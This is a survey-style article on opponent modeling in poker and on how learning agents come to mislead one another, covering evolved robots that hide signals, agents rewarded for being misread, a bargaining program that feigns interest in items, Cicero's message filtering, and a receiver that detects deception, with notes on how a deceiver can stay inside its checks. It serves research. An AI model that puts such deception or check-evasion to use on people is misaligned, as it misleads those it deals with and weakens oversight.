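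In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) recorded a target program playing about five million hands of two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, against an opponent that called and raised at random. They counted how often the target took each action in each type of situation, including the cards it held, and calculated a best response to those frequencies. The most successful counter-strategy won 2.17 small bets per hand from its target, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. But it lost to all seven of the other programs it faced, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand.

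At a real table, folded cards also stay hidden. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes how a counting program called Vexbot could wrongly conclude that its opponent always had a winning hand to show. It would then fold so often that it never saw the hands that would have corrected the mistake.

### A posterior over policies

Southey and colleagues' program instead starts with a probability for each policy the opponent might be using and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the players show their cards, the program multiplies each policy's probability by how likely that policy was to produce the opponent's actions with the cards shown. If either player folds, it averages this likelihood over all the cards the opponent could have held.

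In Kuhn's game, a player can learn about his opponent's habits from a hand she folds, even without seeing her card. Suppose the first player doesn't know whether his opponent always folds a 2 to a bet or folds it two times in three, as in equilibrium. He bets and she folds. If he holds the 1, she must have folded a 2, which is 1.5 times as likely if she always folds a 2. If he holds the 3, she may have folded a 1, which either kind of player would do, so the fold is only 1.2 times as likely if she always folds a 2.

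The program can then play the best response to the whole distribution, to the most probable policy, or to one policy sampled according to the probabilities. The first option amounts to playing the best response to the average policy, because a policy earns the same against a distribution of opponents as against their average. If the bettor in the pot-of-1 game thinks there is a 60% chance that the opponent folds to 80% of bets and a 40% chance that the opponent folds to 55%, the average is 70%, and a bluff again earns 0.4.

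There are far too many possible policies to update the probability of each, so Southey and colleagues picked 1,000 at random before each match. In 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, all three responses won more than Vexbot did. However, the opponents came from the same distribution that the Bayesian programs assumed, which Southey and colleagues acknowledge is the best possible case for their approach. They also assumed that the opponent never changes her policy, which they call unrealistic.

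*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* proves that modeling an opponent from a sample of policies can fail even if the opponent never changes policy. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and none of the sampled policies plays it more than 50%, no weighted average of them can exceed 50% either, however long the match lasts. The paper's method searches all policies for the most probable one. After 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents in Kuhn poker, it was earning 0.573 units per hand.

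| Method | Units per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 0.576 |
| Search over all policies | 0.573 |
| Best response to ten weighted samples | 0.557 |
| The equilibrium policy that does best against each opponent | 0.173 |

Random opponents play badly, so these gains over equilibrium are larger than they would be against most real opponents. The method's guarantee also requires that every decision keeps coming up, and exploitation can prevent this. For example, a player who always opens with a bet never learns what his opponent does after a pass.

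A network can also learn to adapt to an opponent without hand-written statistics. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained one that reads a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. It practised against versions of itself and against simple hand-written players, such as one that raises 95% of the time. In Leduc poker, it won 1.16 big blinds per hand against players it had not met in training. When the researchers hid the record, the same network won 0.52, so roughly half of its winnings depended on what it had seen that opponent do. Nearly all of the test players followed fixed tables of probabilities, so they had no beliefs about the program for it to track. Murgoci and colleagues did not measure its results against opponents who adapt.

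### What happens when the opponent adapts

If the player who folds 70% of the time notices that the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, she can start calling every bet. The bettor's average payoff then falls from 0.85 to 0.5, below the 0.75 he could have guaranteed.

| Losing hands he bluffs with | Against the 70% folder | After she switches to always calling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
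| 60% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A player who always bluffs earns 0.10 units per deal more than he would with equilibrium play while his opponent's habit lasts, and 0.25 units less once it ends. If he gains 2 extra units over twenty deals, he will lose them within eight deals of the habit ending.

She may also detect his change of strategy sooner than he detected her habit. At equilibrium he checks one deal in four, so he would go ten deals without a check only about 6% of the time. Ten deals without a check therefore give her about as much evidence as 14 folds in 20 bets gave him. An equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 whatever she does, so she loses nothing by folding too often until he tries to exploit it. A cunning opponent could fold too often on purpose, to lure him into a strategy she can exploit.

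Similarly, in the Leduc experiment by Začiragić and colleagues, DQN won more than 55% of its games against CFR early in training, but its win rate settled between 46% and 49% as CFR adapted.

### Limiting the damage

Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as she can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a modified game that begins with a chance move, which determines whether the opponent must follow the model. Only the opponent sees the result. The agent plays its equilibrium policy for the modified game.

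In the pot-of-1 game, always bluffing earns 0.85 if the model is right and 0.5 if the opponent plays her best reply, an average of 0.85*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 0.75 from equilibrium play only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that threshold, the restricted response is equilibrium play, and above it, the bettor always bluffs. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a familiar program whose new version is expected to play 75% of hands as the old one did. With *p* at 75%, always bluffing would average 0.7625, slightly more than equilibrium play.

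Larger games offer better compromises. Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that, in a simplified version of hold'em, a perfect opponent could win only about 0.1 small bets per hand from each response. They then played the responses in the full game. The averages below cover eight opponents, including the target.

| Target program | Full best response, against target | Average | Restricted response, against target | Average |
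|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |

A program that played close to equilibrium averaged 56. The restricted responses won much less from the weakest targets, but they avoided the heavy losses to other opponents.

A stricter standard allows no expected loss at all. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied repeated games in which the amount an agent may risk depends on the match so far. For example, an agent might risk only what its opponent's mistakes have already given it. This is impossible in the pot-of-1 game, because the folder's habit gives an equilibrium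 bettor no surplus to risk, and any extra bluffing could take him below 0.75.

An agent can also mix the two policies, playing the best response with probability *λ* and equilibrium otherwise. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) analyze this mixture in matching pennies, with 1 unit at stake. Suppose the agent believes that its opponent always plays heads. If the belief is right, the mixture earns *λ*, 1 − *λ* less than the best available. If the opponent always plays tails instead, the mixture earns −*λ*, 1 + *λ* less than the best available. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and Li and colleagues prove that no other policy can improve on this trade-off.

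An agent can exploit an opponent more safely in poker than in matching pennies, but only if it hedges in the right way. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a program that looks for habits clearly different from equilibrium and calculates a restricted response to them. It rejects the response if a perfect opponent could win more than a set amount from it. In Leduc hold'em, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program ended up winning 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, averaged over 24 scripted opponents. A program with perfect knowledge of those opponents would have gained 1.17. Another program used the same evidence but switched at random between equilibrium and a full best response. It gained 0.23, but a perfect opponent could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it.

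Li and Huang also tested the program against an opponent that displayed a strong habit as bait, waited for the program to exploit it, and then switched to the best reply. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit in place and 1.25 without it.

This caution slows exploitation. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a shift in an action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes about a thousand observations, while an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for each type of situation. Exploring to get more evidence is risky, so *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies one limit on expected loss to every policy an agent uses, including those it tries only to gather information.

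### Beliefs about beliefs

Some opponent models include the opponent's beliefs. The version of *Bayes' Bluff* for Texas hold'em describes an opponent's whole policy with ten parameters chosen by a poker expert. Five describe how she plays, such as how her bluffing rate compares with the optimal rate, and five describe how she thinks the program plays. Southey and colleagues did not test whether the last five improved the program's results.

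A more general framework is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state of its world and keeps a probability for each state the world might be in. In the interactive version, the agent also keeps probabilities for what the other agent believes.

The pot-of-1 game can illustrate two levels of exploitation. At the first level, the caller thinks the bettor is either an honest player who bets only winning hands or a wild one who bets everything. Let *w* be the probability she gives to the wild type before he acts. A wild player bets twice as often as an honest one, and half of his bets are bluffs. When she sees a bet, the chance that it is a bluff is therefore *w*/(1 + *w*). Calling is profitable if that chance is more than a third, so she calls if *w*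 is above one half.

At the second level, the bettor has a belief about *w*. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that *w* is 0.2, in which case she folds, and a 30% chance that *w* is 0.8, in which case she calls. He expects a bluff to earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same estimate he would get by counting her folds.

The two methods start to differ as play goes on. Suppose he bets and she folds, so he learns that *w* was 0.2. Each bet she sees doubles the odds she gives to the wild type.

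| Earlier bets in a row | Her *w* | Chance that the next bet is a bluff | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 | Fold |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Fold |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Either |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 | Call |

If she folds to the first three bets, a simple count predicts that she will fold to the fourth, but the second-level model predicts a call. The model also shows him how to keep bluffing. A wild player never checks, so one check with a losing hand would convince her that he is honest, and she would fold to his later bets. He gives up the profit from one bluff to make the next ones safer. A bettor who counted her replies separately after each run of bets could learn the same pattern, and a later section discusses when such predictions are enough.

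Each further level of belief takes much more computation to model. If the caller also wondered what her opponent believed about *w*, she would need a probability distribution over his possible distributions. With ten candidate models at each level, she would have to track 100 combinations for two levels and 1,000 for three.

In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by having the agent track only how many levels others reason. A level-0 player acts at random or follows a simple rule, and a player at each higher level plays a best response to the levels below. The agent starts with an estimate of the average level and revises it after each round. For instance, if its initial estimate is 1, weighted as two observations, and it then sees three rounds of level-2 play, its estimate rises to (2 + 6)/(2 + 3) =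 1.6.

If each level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below, the agent solves one planning problem per level at the start and can reuse the answers. If each level instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels, the agent has to solve the problems again whenever its estimate of the mixture changes. These solutions are approximate, because no algorithm can solve the exact problem in every case. Zhu and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much the extra levels would improve the agent's results. Their agents also see the full state of the game, so they have no false beliefs about hidden cards to exploit.

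### Steering how an opponent learns

An agent can also change an opponent's future behaviour by influencing what she learns, which is called opponent shaping. Suppose the caller in the pot-of-1 game starts by calling half of all bets. After each round of many deals, she works out how much more she would have earned per deal by calling every bet than by folding, and changes her calling rate by a fifth of that amount.

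In the first round, the bettor never bluffs. He still averages 0.75 because she calls at the equilibrium rate. Calling every bet would have cost her 0.5 per deal, so she lowers her calling rate to 40%. In the second round, he bluffs with every losing hand and averages 0.80. Calling every bet would now have earned her 0.5 per deal, so she raises her rate back to 50%. By repeating the cycle, he averages 0.775, more than an equilibrium policy can earn. He has to know her calling rate and how she adjusts it, but he doesn't need to estimate what she thinks he holds.

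The best-known method for influencing how an opponent learns is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent estimates how a change in its own policy would alter the opponent's next learning step and accounts for that effect when it updates. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate and to retaliate against defection, while ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule to be known or estimated. In 2022, Lu and colleagues removed this requirement with a method that learns by trial and error over the opponent's whole course of learning.

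In *The Gift Exchange Game*, Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019) studied a deliberately simple game where an agent tries to get its opponent to settle on an action the agent prefers. They searched for the best policies against an opponent that learns, using simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which ones to keep. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* combines opponent shaping with belief modelling.

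## When do learning agents start to send each other misleading signals?

Poker bets carry information because they put money at risk, but many other signals involve no such risk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that a receiver might distrust ordinary messages because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't committed to anything, and the receiver often can't check them. Economists call such messages cheap talk. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that learns nothing by asking job applicants how good they are, because they all say they are good.

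### What a free message can convey

Applicants all want the firm to believe the same thing, whatever the truth is. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the more common case where the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. In the standard example, as given in lecture notes from Columbia University, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver chooses an action, and each player loses the square of the distance between that action and the one they wanted.

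Suppose the number is the right budget for a project, in millions. A manager knows it, and a director has to set the budget. The director wants to set it exactly right, but the manager always wants 0.1 more. If she believed his figures, he would add 0.1 to each of them. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2. Because he would offset any such correction, he cannot credibly report the exact number.

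Two vague messages can keep the manager truthful. Suppose he reports "low" when the right budget is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The director's best response is to set the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right budget is 0.2, the manager would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". If it is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, which is equally far from both.

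The same reasoning gives the rule for any bias *b*. At the boundary between two ranges, the sender's preferred action (the boundary plus *b*) must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses. If the lower range has width *w* and the upper has width *W*, the halfway point is (*W* − *w*)/4 above the boundary. So each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, and *N* ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

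| Sender's bias | Most ranges possible | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the right budget. With only one range, the message conveys no information. This outcome is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because a sender has no reason to prefer one message over another if the receiver ignores them all. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the sender learns the number, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges.

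Nobody is fooled in these equilibria, because "low" always means below 0.3 and is always true. As interests diverge, free messages become vaguer but no more misleading, which fits Sobel's later proof that free messages can't be used to bluff in equilibrium. A free signal can still mislead if the receiver hasn't yet learned to discount it, or if the sender can't avoid revealing some information. Agents that are still learning often meet one or both conditions.

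### Learning to talk to a rival

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks that learn by trial and error can communicate when their interests conflict. The sender sees a target on a circle and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's own target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's, and each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. When the targets are 0° apart, the agents' interests match, and when they are 180° apart, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

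The sender learned by a policy-gradient method and the receiver by directly reducing its own loss. Neither had a model of the other's beliefs or a reward for misleading. If messages carry no information, each agent's loss averages 90°, so a combined loss below 180° shows that they carried some. The combined loss rose with the angle between the targets, and at angles of 120° or more the messages carried almost no information.

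This broadly matches the theory, but part of the rise comes from the rules of the game, because the combined loss equals the angle between the targets even when the receiver is perfectly informed. The researchers also reported the best of 100 training set-ups at each angle, which shows that rivals can learn to communicate but not that they usually will.

In a second version, the message was a continuous number instead of a symbol. With targets 120° or 150° apart, the best-performing receivers found their own targets almost exactly. The senders therefore lost nearly 120° or 150°, but would have lost only 90° if their messages had conveyed nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, because one agent does worse than it would without communication. The receiver gains by learning the truth from a sender that would do better to hide it, so this is not deception.

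A sender that can hide the truth may learn to do so. In an existing negotiation game, two agents divide a pool of items that each values differently. When neither could see the other's proposals, the agent that moved first took nearly everything. Noukhovitch and colleagues then let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. The first mover hid everything, while the other agent tried to communicate. After the researchers changed how the game ended, both agents did badly without sharing information, and both learned to share it.

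### Robots that hide food

An agent that stays silent can still give itself away by its position or movements. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated groups of ten robots searching an arena for food. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close up. It gained a point for each moment spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the other robots, without losing points. Only eight robots could feed at once, so attracting others to the food could lower a robot's own score.

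Each robot's controller was a set of 30 numbers that connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for steering and one for the light. The researchers began with random numbers. In each of 500 generations, they selected a fifth of the robots and recombined and mutated their numbers. They ran 20 separate lines for each set of conditions.

When the robots in a group were genetically identical and the researchers selected whole groups, the robots learned to help one another. In 12 of the 20 lines they lit up mainly near the food, and in the other eight mainly near the poison. When the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, robots in every line tended to light up far from the food. In 17 lines, other robots still approached the light. These groups scored worse than similar groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

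This is functional deception by agents with almost no capacity to represent one another. The controller had no model of belief, and its only memory was a quickly fading trace of having touched food or poison. *After 150 years of watching* concludes that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge in very simple systems, so researchers comparing species should look at how complex or context-independent the deception is.

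In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) explain why robots kept approaching a light that led them away from food. The first generations lit up at random. As robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from that direction. Approaching blue light became a good way to find food, and selection favored robots that did it. Robots benefited from keeping their own lights off near the food only after this attraction to blue light had evolved.

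To measure this, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by how much blue light they contained, and recorded how often the food lay in each. Their index of information is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its position is fully predictable from the light. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, about the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. It then fell steeply over the next 30 generations but never reached zero.

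The signal survived because the pressure to hide it weakened as it became a poorer guide to food. When blue light reliably indicated food, a robot that lit up while feeding soon attracted others. Once the light was unreliable, fewer robots followed it, so lighting up put a robot at little disadvantage. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mutation helped maintain this variety. With mutations a hundred times rarer, robots lit up near food a third less often, but the light was just as informative because more robots had gathered there.

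The 2007 paper describes the lights as deception and the 2009 paper describes them as suppressed information, and both can be right. Blue light was still a weak clue to the food's location overall, so following it made some sense, but a particular light far from the food could mislead a robot that followed it. Similarly, bets in poker can be evidence of a strong hand in general, even though a particular bluff can mislead an opponent.

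### Robbers and false exits

A robot can reveal its destination just by moving towards it. In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained a robber to leave a small grid by an exit that only the robber knows. A police controller watches the robber move and sends one unit to an exit at each step. Both agents learned by deep Q-learning, as the DQN agent did in the poker experiment described earlier.

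The robber was rewarded for escaping and penalized for taking time and for recent police deployments to the true exit. The police got a higher reward for sending units to the exit the robber had just moved towards. Neither reward included a term for beliefs, and neither agent had a separate model of what the other believed. The measure of deception was the share of police units sent to false exits.

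| Grid without obstacles | Police | Trained robber | Shortest-path robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | Trained | 28.57% | 28.57% |
| Four exits | Random | 64.29% | 64.29% |

These results give little support to Mareddy and Maity's conclusion that the robber learned to deceive. A robber that takes the shortest route to the exit "misleads" the police just as much, because the first steps of that route can point to several exits. The 28.57% is also well below the 50% expected at the false exit if the police were guessing. With obstacles, the trained robber did better than the shortest-path robber in some tests, but much of the difference may come from navigation, because the shortest-path robber often hit obstacles, which cut its games short.

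### Rewarding an agent for being misread

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, took the opposite approach and made other agents' beliefs part of the reward. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts down trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so the red soldier has a reason to pass for green or blue.

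In half of the training runs, red earned an extra reward for actions that would make observers think it less likely to be red. Aitchison and colleagues call this Bayesian belief manipulation. For each observer, the program calculates

*ρ* = (how likely a red player would be to take this action) / (how likely the observer would think the action, given her current beliefs about the player's team)

and pays a bonus of −log *ρ*. By Bayes' rule, *ρ* is the factor by which the observer should multiply her probability that the player is red. If it is below one, she becomes less suspicious and the bonus is positive.

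For example, a blue observer who goes only by the number of players on each team gives another soldier a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. With some made-up probabilities for each action, the bonuses would be:

| Action | Red does this | Green does this | Blue does this | Her new probability of red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a tree | 10% | 50% | 10% | 11% | +0.59 |
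| Shoot at the general | 50% | 5% | 0% | 91% | −1.51 |

If she is already certain that the player is red, *ρ* is one and the bonus is zero, so red gains nothing by pretending. The bonus also depends on what she can see. Shooting at the general reveals red's team to her only if she knows he is there, so the program has to estimate both what she thinks red is doing and which team she thinks red is on. It learned to make these second-order estimates by comparing them with the other agents' actual predictions during training.

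The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient method, in four runs with the bonus and four without. The main measure was the average probability that blue players gave to other players' true teams. It was 0.62 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.71 when it had not. With so few runs the difference is uncertain, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.54 to 0.70 and 0.64 to 0.78). Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 with the bonus, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10, so it still usually lost.

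Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or that it may be hard to learn. Red scored somewhat higher when trained with the bonus, which is some evidence that deception is hard to learn. A poker program gets the result of a bluff by the end of the hand, while a red soldier may have to act like a lumberjack for many moves before it benefits.

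Green became increasingly deceptive even though it never received the bonus. The researchers measured this by calculating the bonus its actions would have earned. They suspect that once red pretended to be green, blue became hostile to agents that appeared to be green, so green had to hide which team it was on to survive.

The researchers use the part of the program that estimates beliefs only to calculate the bonus, and they discard it after training. The trained red player therefore misleads blue without explicitly computing what blue believes. Its policy network may have learned to do some of that calculation, or only that some actions are safer than others. Aitchison and colleagues did not probe the network to find out.

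### Buyers who hide what they want

Agents can also use a built-in model of belief while they play. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, gave such a model to both a buyer and a seller. The seller tries to infer the buyer's preferences from its choices. Both agents plan with an interactive POMDP, which tracks beliefs about beliefs, and each maximises only its own reward, which has no explicit term for deception.

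*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes how buyers that reasoned more deeply deceived the seller by pretending to want an item they didn't want. The seller formed a false belief about the buyer's tastes and offered the item the buyer did want at a lower price. More sophisticated sellers became sceptical and either reinterpreted the buyer's choices or ignored them.

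The 2023 study measured this with mutual information, the amount that the buyer's choices reveal about its preferences. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to prefer either of two items. If it always picks its favourite, the choice reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the favourite. If it picks its favourite 75% of the time, the choice reveals 0.19 bits, and at 50% it reveals nothing. But a buyer that always picks the other item also reveals one bit, because a seller who notices the pattern can infer that the favourite is the item not chosen. This is why a sceptical seller might reinterpret some signals and discard others. Low mutual information shows that a buyer is hiding its preferences, but it doesn't show that the seller believes anything false.

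Reward-seeking and a model of the other agent's beliefs can together be enough to produce deception, as they were for the buyers. The model isn't necessary, though, since the robots deceived without one.

### Detecting deception without understanding it

In these recursive models, an agent can reason only about others that reason less deeply than it does. A buyer that models the seller's beliefs can therefore fool a seller that can't model such a buyer. The 2024 paper by Alon and colleagues shows how the less sophisticated agent can protect itself by noticing that something is wrong, even if it can't tell what.

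The main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver knows about two kinds of sender. A strategic sender starts low and raises its offers when the receiver rejects them, so the receiver earns more by rejecting low offers. A random sender ignores the receiver's responses, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

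A more sophisticated sender simulates and exploits these inferences. It opens with a generous offer, which a strategic sender would be unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Since a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, a low one doesn't count against that conclusion, and the receiver keeps accepting. The sender has a built-in second-order belief model and gets no reward for deception beyond the money it keeps. The researchers measured the deception by the receiver's false belief about the sender's type and by the gap between the reward the receiver expected and what it got.

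The receiver's mistake is to ask only which of the senders it knows about best explains the offers. It could also ask whether any of them explains the offers well. A truly random sender would make five offers in a row of 0.2 or less only about 0.15% of the time. Alon and colleagues add two checks of this kind:

- whether the offers are about as varied as that type of sender would make them, which the program tests by seeing how far a standard file-compression method can shrink the sequence
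- whether the receiver's total reward falls within the range it would expect from that type

If no known type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer. This costs the receiver money too, but the threat works because the sophisticated sender can predict it. In the simulations, senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more, which narrowed the gap in earnings. The researchers also tested a zero-sum game, in which the suspicious agent instead switches to the policy with the best worst-case payoff.

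The checks have to allow for honest senders that look deceptive by chance. Strict settings leave a deceiver less room, but they also lead the receiver to reject offers from senders that really are random, which lowers the receiver's average reward from them. A sender that knows exactly how the checks work can still stay just inside the limits and deceive the receiver about what kind of sender it is, but it has to offer enough to make the disguise convincing.

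## How do agents mislead in bargaining and diplomacy?

A poker player who bluffs says nothing false, because a bet has no accepted meaning. An agent that bargains in words can claim to want something it doesn't, or promise a move it won't make. The other players can later compare what it said with what it did, which matters if they have to deal with it again.

A broken promise is still hard to interpret. If a player promises to support another player's army and then doesn't, whether he lied depends on what he planned when he made the promise.

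| Planned when promising support | Did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | A sincere promise, kept |
| Support | Attack | A sincere promise, then a change of plan |
| Attack | Attack | A planned lie |
| Attack | Support | A lie that came true |

Someone who sees only an agent's words and actions can't tell whether a broken promise was a planned lie or a change of plan. If the agent learned to talk by imitating people, it may also have had no plan when it made the promise and only produced words that people often use in that situation.

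### Pretending to want the books

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in English. Two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The set is worth 10 points in total to each player, and neither can see the other's values for the items. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It learned to predict both sides' words and wrote fluent English, but it compromised too easily. They then had it practise against a fixed copy of the imitation model, making the words that led to good deals more likely. They kept the copy fixed because when both programs were learning, their language drifted away from human language.

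The strongest version also planned by simulating dialogues. Before each turn, it wrote ten possible messages and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each one, writing both sides' messages itself. It then sent the message with the highest average score.

In one negotiation with a person, the program valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. The person valued each book at 1 point, and each hat and the ball at 2. The program first offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, complaining that the ball was worth nothing, which was also untrue. The program then asked for only the hats, and the person agreed.

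| Split | Program's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Program's first offer: the person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: the person gets the books and the ball | 10 | 6 |
| Alternative: the person also gets one hat | 5 | 8 |

The program gave up four books it did not want, and the person gained 4 points. If the program had asked for only the hats at the start, it could have conceded only a hat.

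Suppose there is a 40% chance that the person will turn down any first offer and insist on a concession. An honest opening then earns the program 10 points 60% of the time and 5 points otherwise, an average of 8. If the program first pretends to want the books, it can concede them later and still earn 10 points. Pretending is worthwhile if the person walks away from such a greedy offer less than one time in five.

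To make this calculation, the program needs to predict how the person will reply to each offer. The person may accept the final deal because he thinks the program wanted the books, but in its simulated dialogues the program only has to predict that he will accept. Lewis and colleagues say that deceit requires forming hypotheses about the other agent's beliefs. Their method has no step that computes those beliefs, and they did not test whether the network had learned to represent them.

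"Deal or No Deal?" (Lewis et al., 2017) reports "numerous cases" of feigned interest in worthless items but doesn't say how many. A program that asks for nearly everything and then backs down would often appear to feign interest in this way. Comparing how often the imitation model and the reward-trained model asked for such items would show whether training for reward had increased the behaviour.

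The tactics also worked much better on the simulated partner than on people.

| Program | Partner | Program's score | Partner's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation model | 5.4 | 5.5 | 88% |
| Reward training and simulated dialogues | Imitation model | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94% |
| Imitation only | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| Reward training and simulated dialogues | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

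These averages count a failed negotiation as zero. When the tougher program reached a deal with a person, it got better terms than the imitation model did, but so many people walked away that its average was no higher. The program had learned to exploit a partner that gave in more readily than people do.

The program also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. The researchers suggest that because such phrases usually come just before the end of the human dialogues, the program may have learned that messages containing them tend to lead to a deal. This explanation doesn't require the program to have any model of its partner's mind.

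### How Cicero chooses its words

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves at the same time. Players usually need help from one another to advance, but no agreement is binding.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) explains that self-play alone does not work well in this game, because programs settle on habits that human allies don't share. Cicero therefore starts from records of human play, including 40,408 games with dialogue.

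To predict another player's move, Cicero combines what people tend to do after such a conversation with what would benefit that player. It gives an action *a* a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / *λ*)

Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a network that imitates people assigns to the action, given the board and the conversation. *Q*(*a*) is how much the action would benefit the player, and *λ* sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation network. Suppose an ally has promised peace, and the imitation network puts the chance of an attack at 10%. The predicted chance rises to 23% if attacking is worth *λ* more to the ally than keeping the peace, and to 69% if it is worth 3*λ* more. Cicero can therefore raise its estimate that the ally will break the promise without judging whether the ally is lying.

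When Cicero predicts what England will do, it uses only the conversation between England and itself. From that conversation it estimates likely moves for both players, including what England would expect Cicero to do. If Cicero has secretly agreed with Germany to attack England, it has to predict what England will do without knowing about the agreement. Cicero's estimate of England's expectations is closer to a second-order belief about a real opponent than anything in Pluribus or ReBeL, because it concerns what one player would expect after a particular conversation, and that player can be wrong. As in those programs, the designers built the calculation in.

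Cicero next picks the move that does best against its predictions. It bases each message on an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and the recipient. For the current turn, its own part of the intent is the move it plans to make. The recipient's part is whichever plausible move would help Cicero most. Cicero recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

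The designers took other steps to make the messages match the plan. They trained a network to label human messages with the moves those messages referred to, using turns in which players seemed to be telling the truth. They removed the 5% of turns most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". During play, a filter rejected messages that made the planned moves seem less likely. In tests, it caught 65% of the messages that didn't match the plan.

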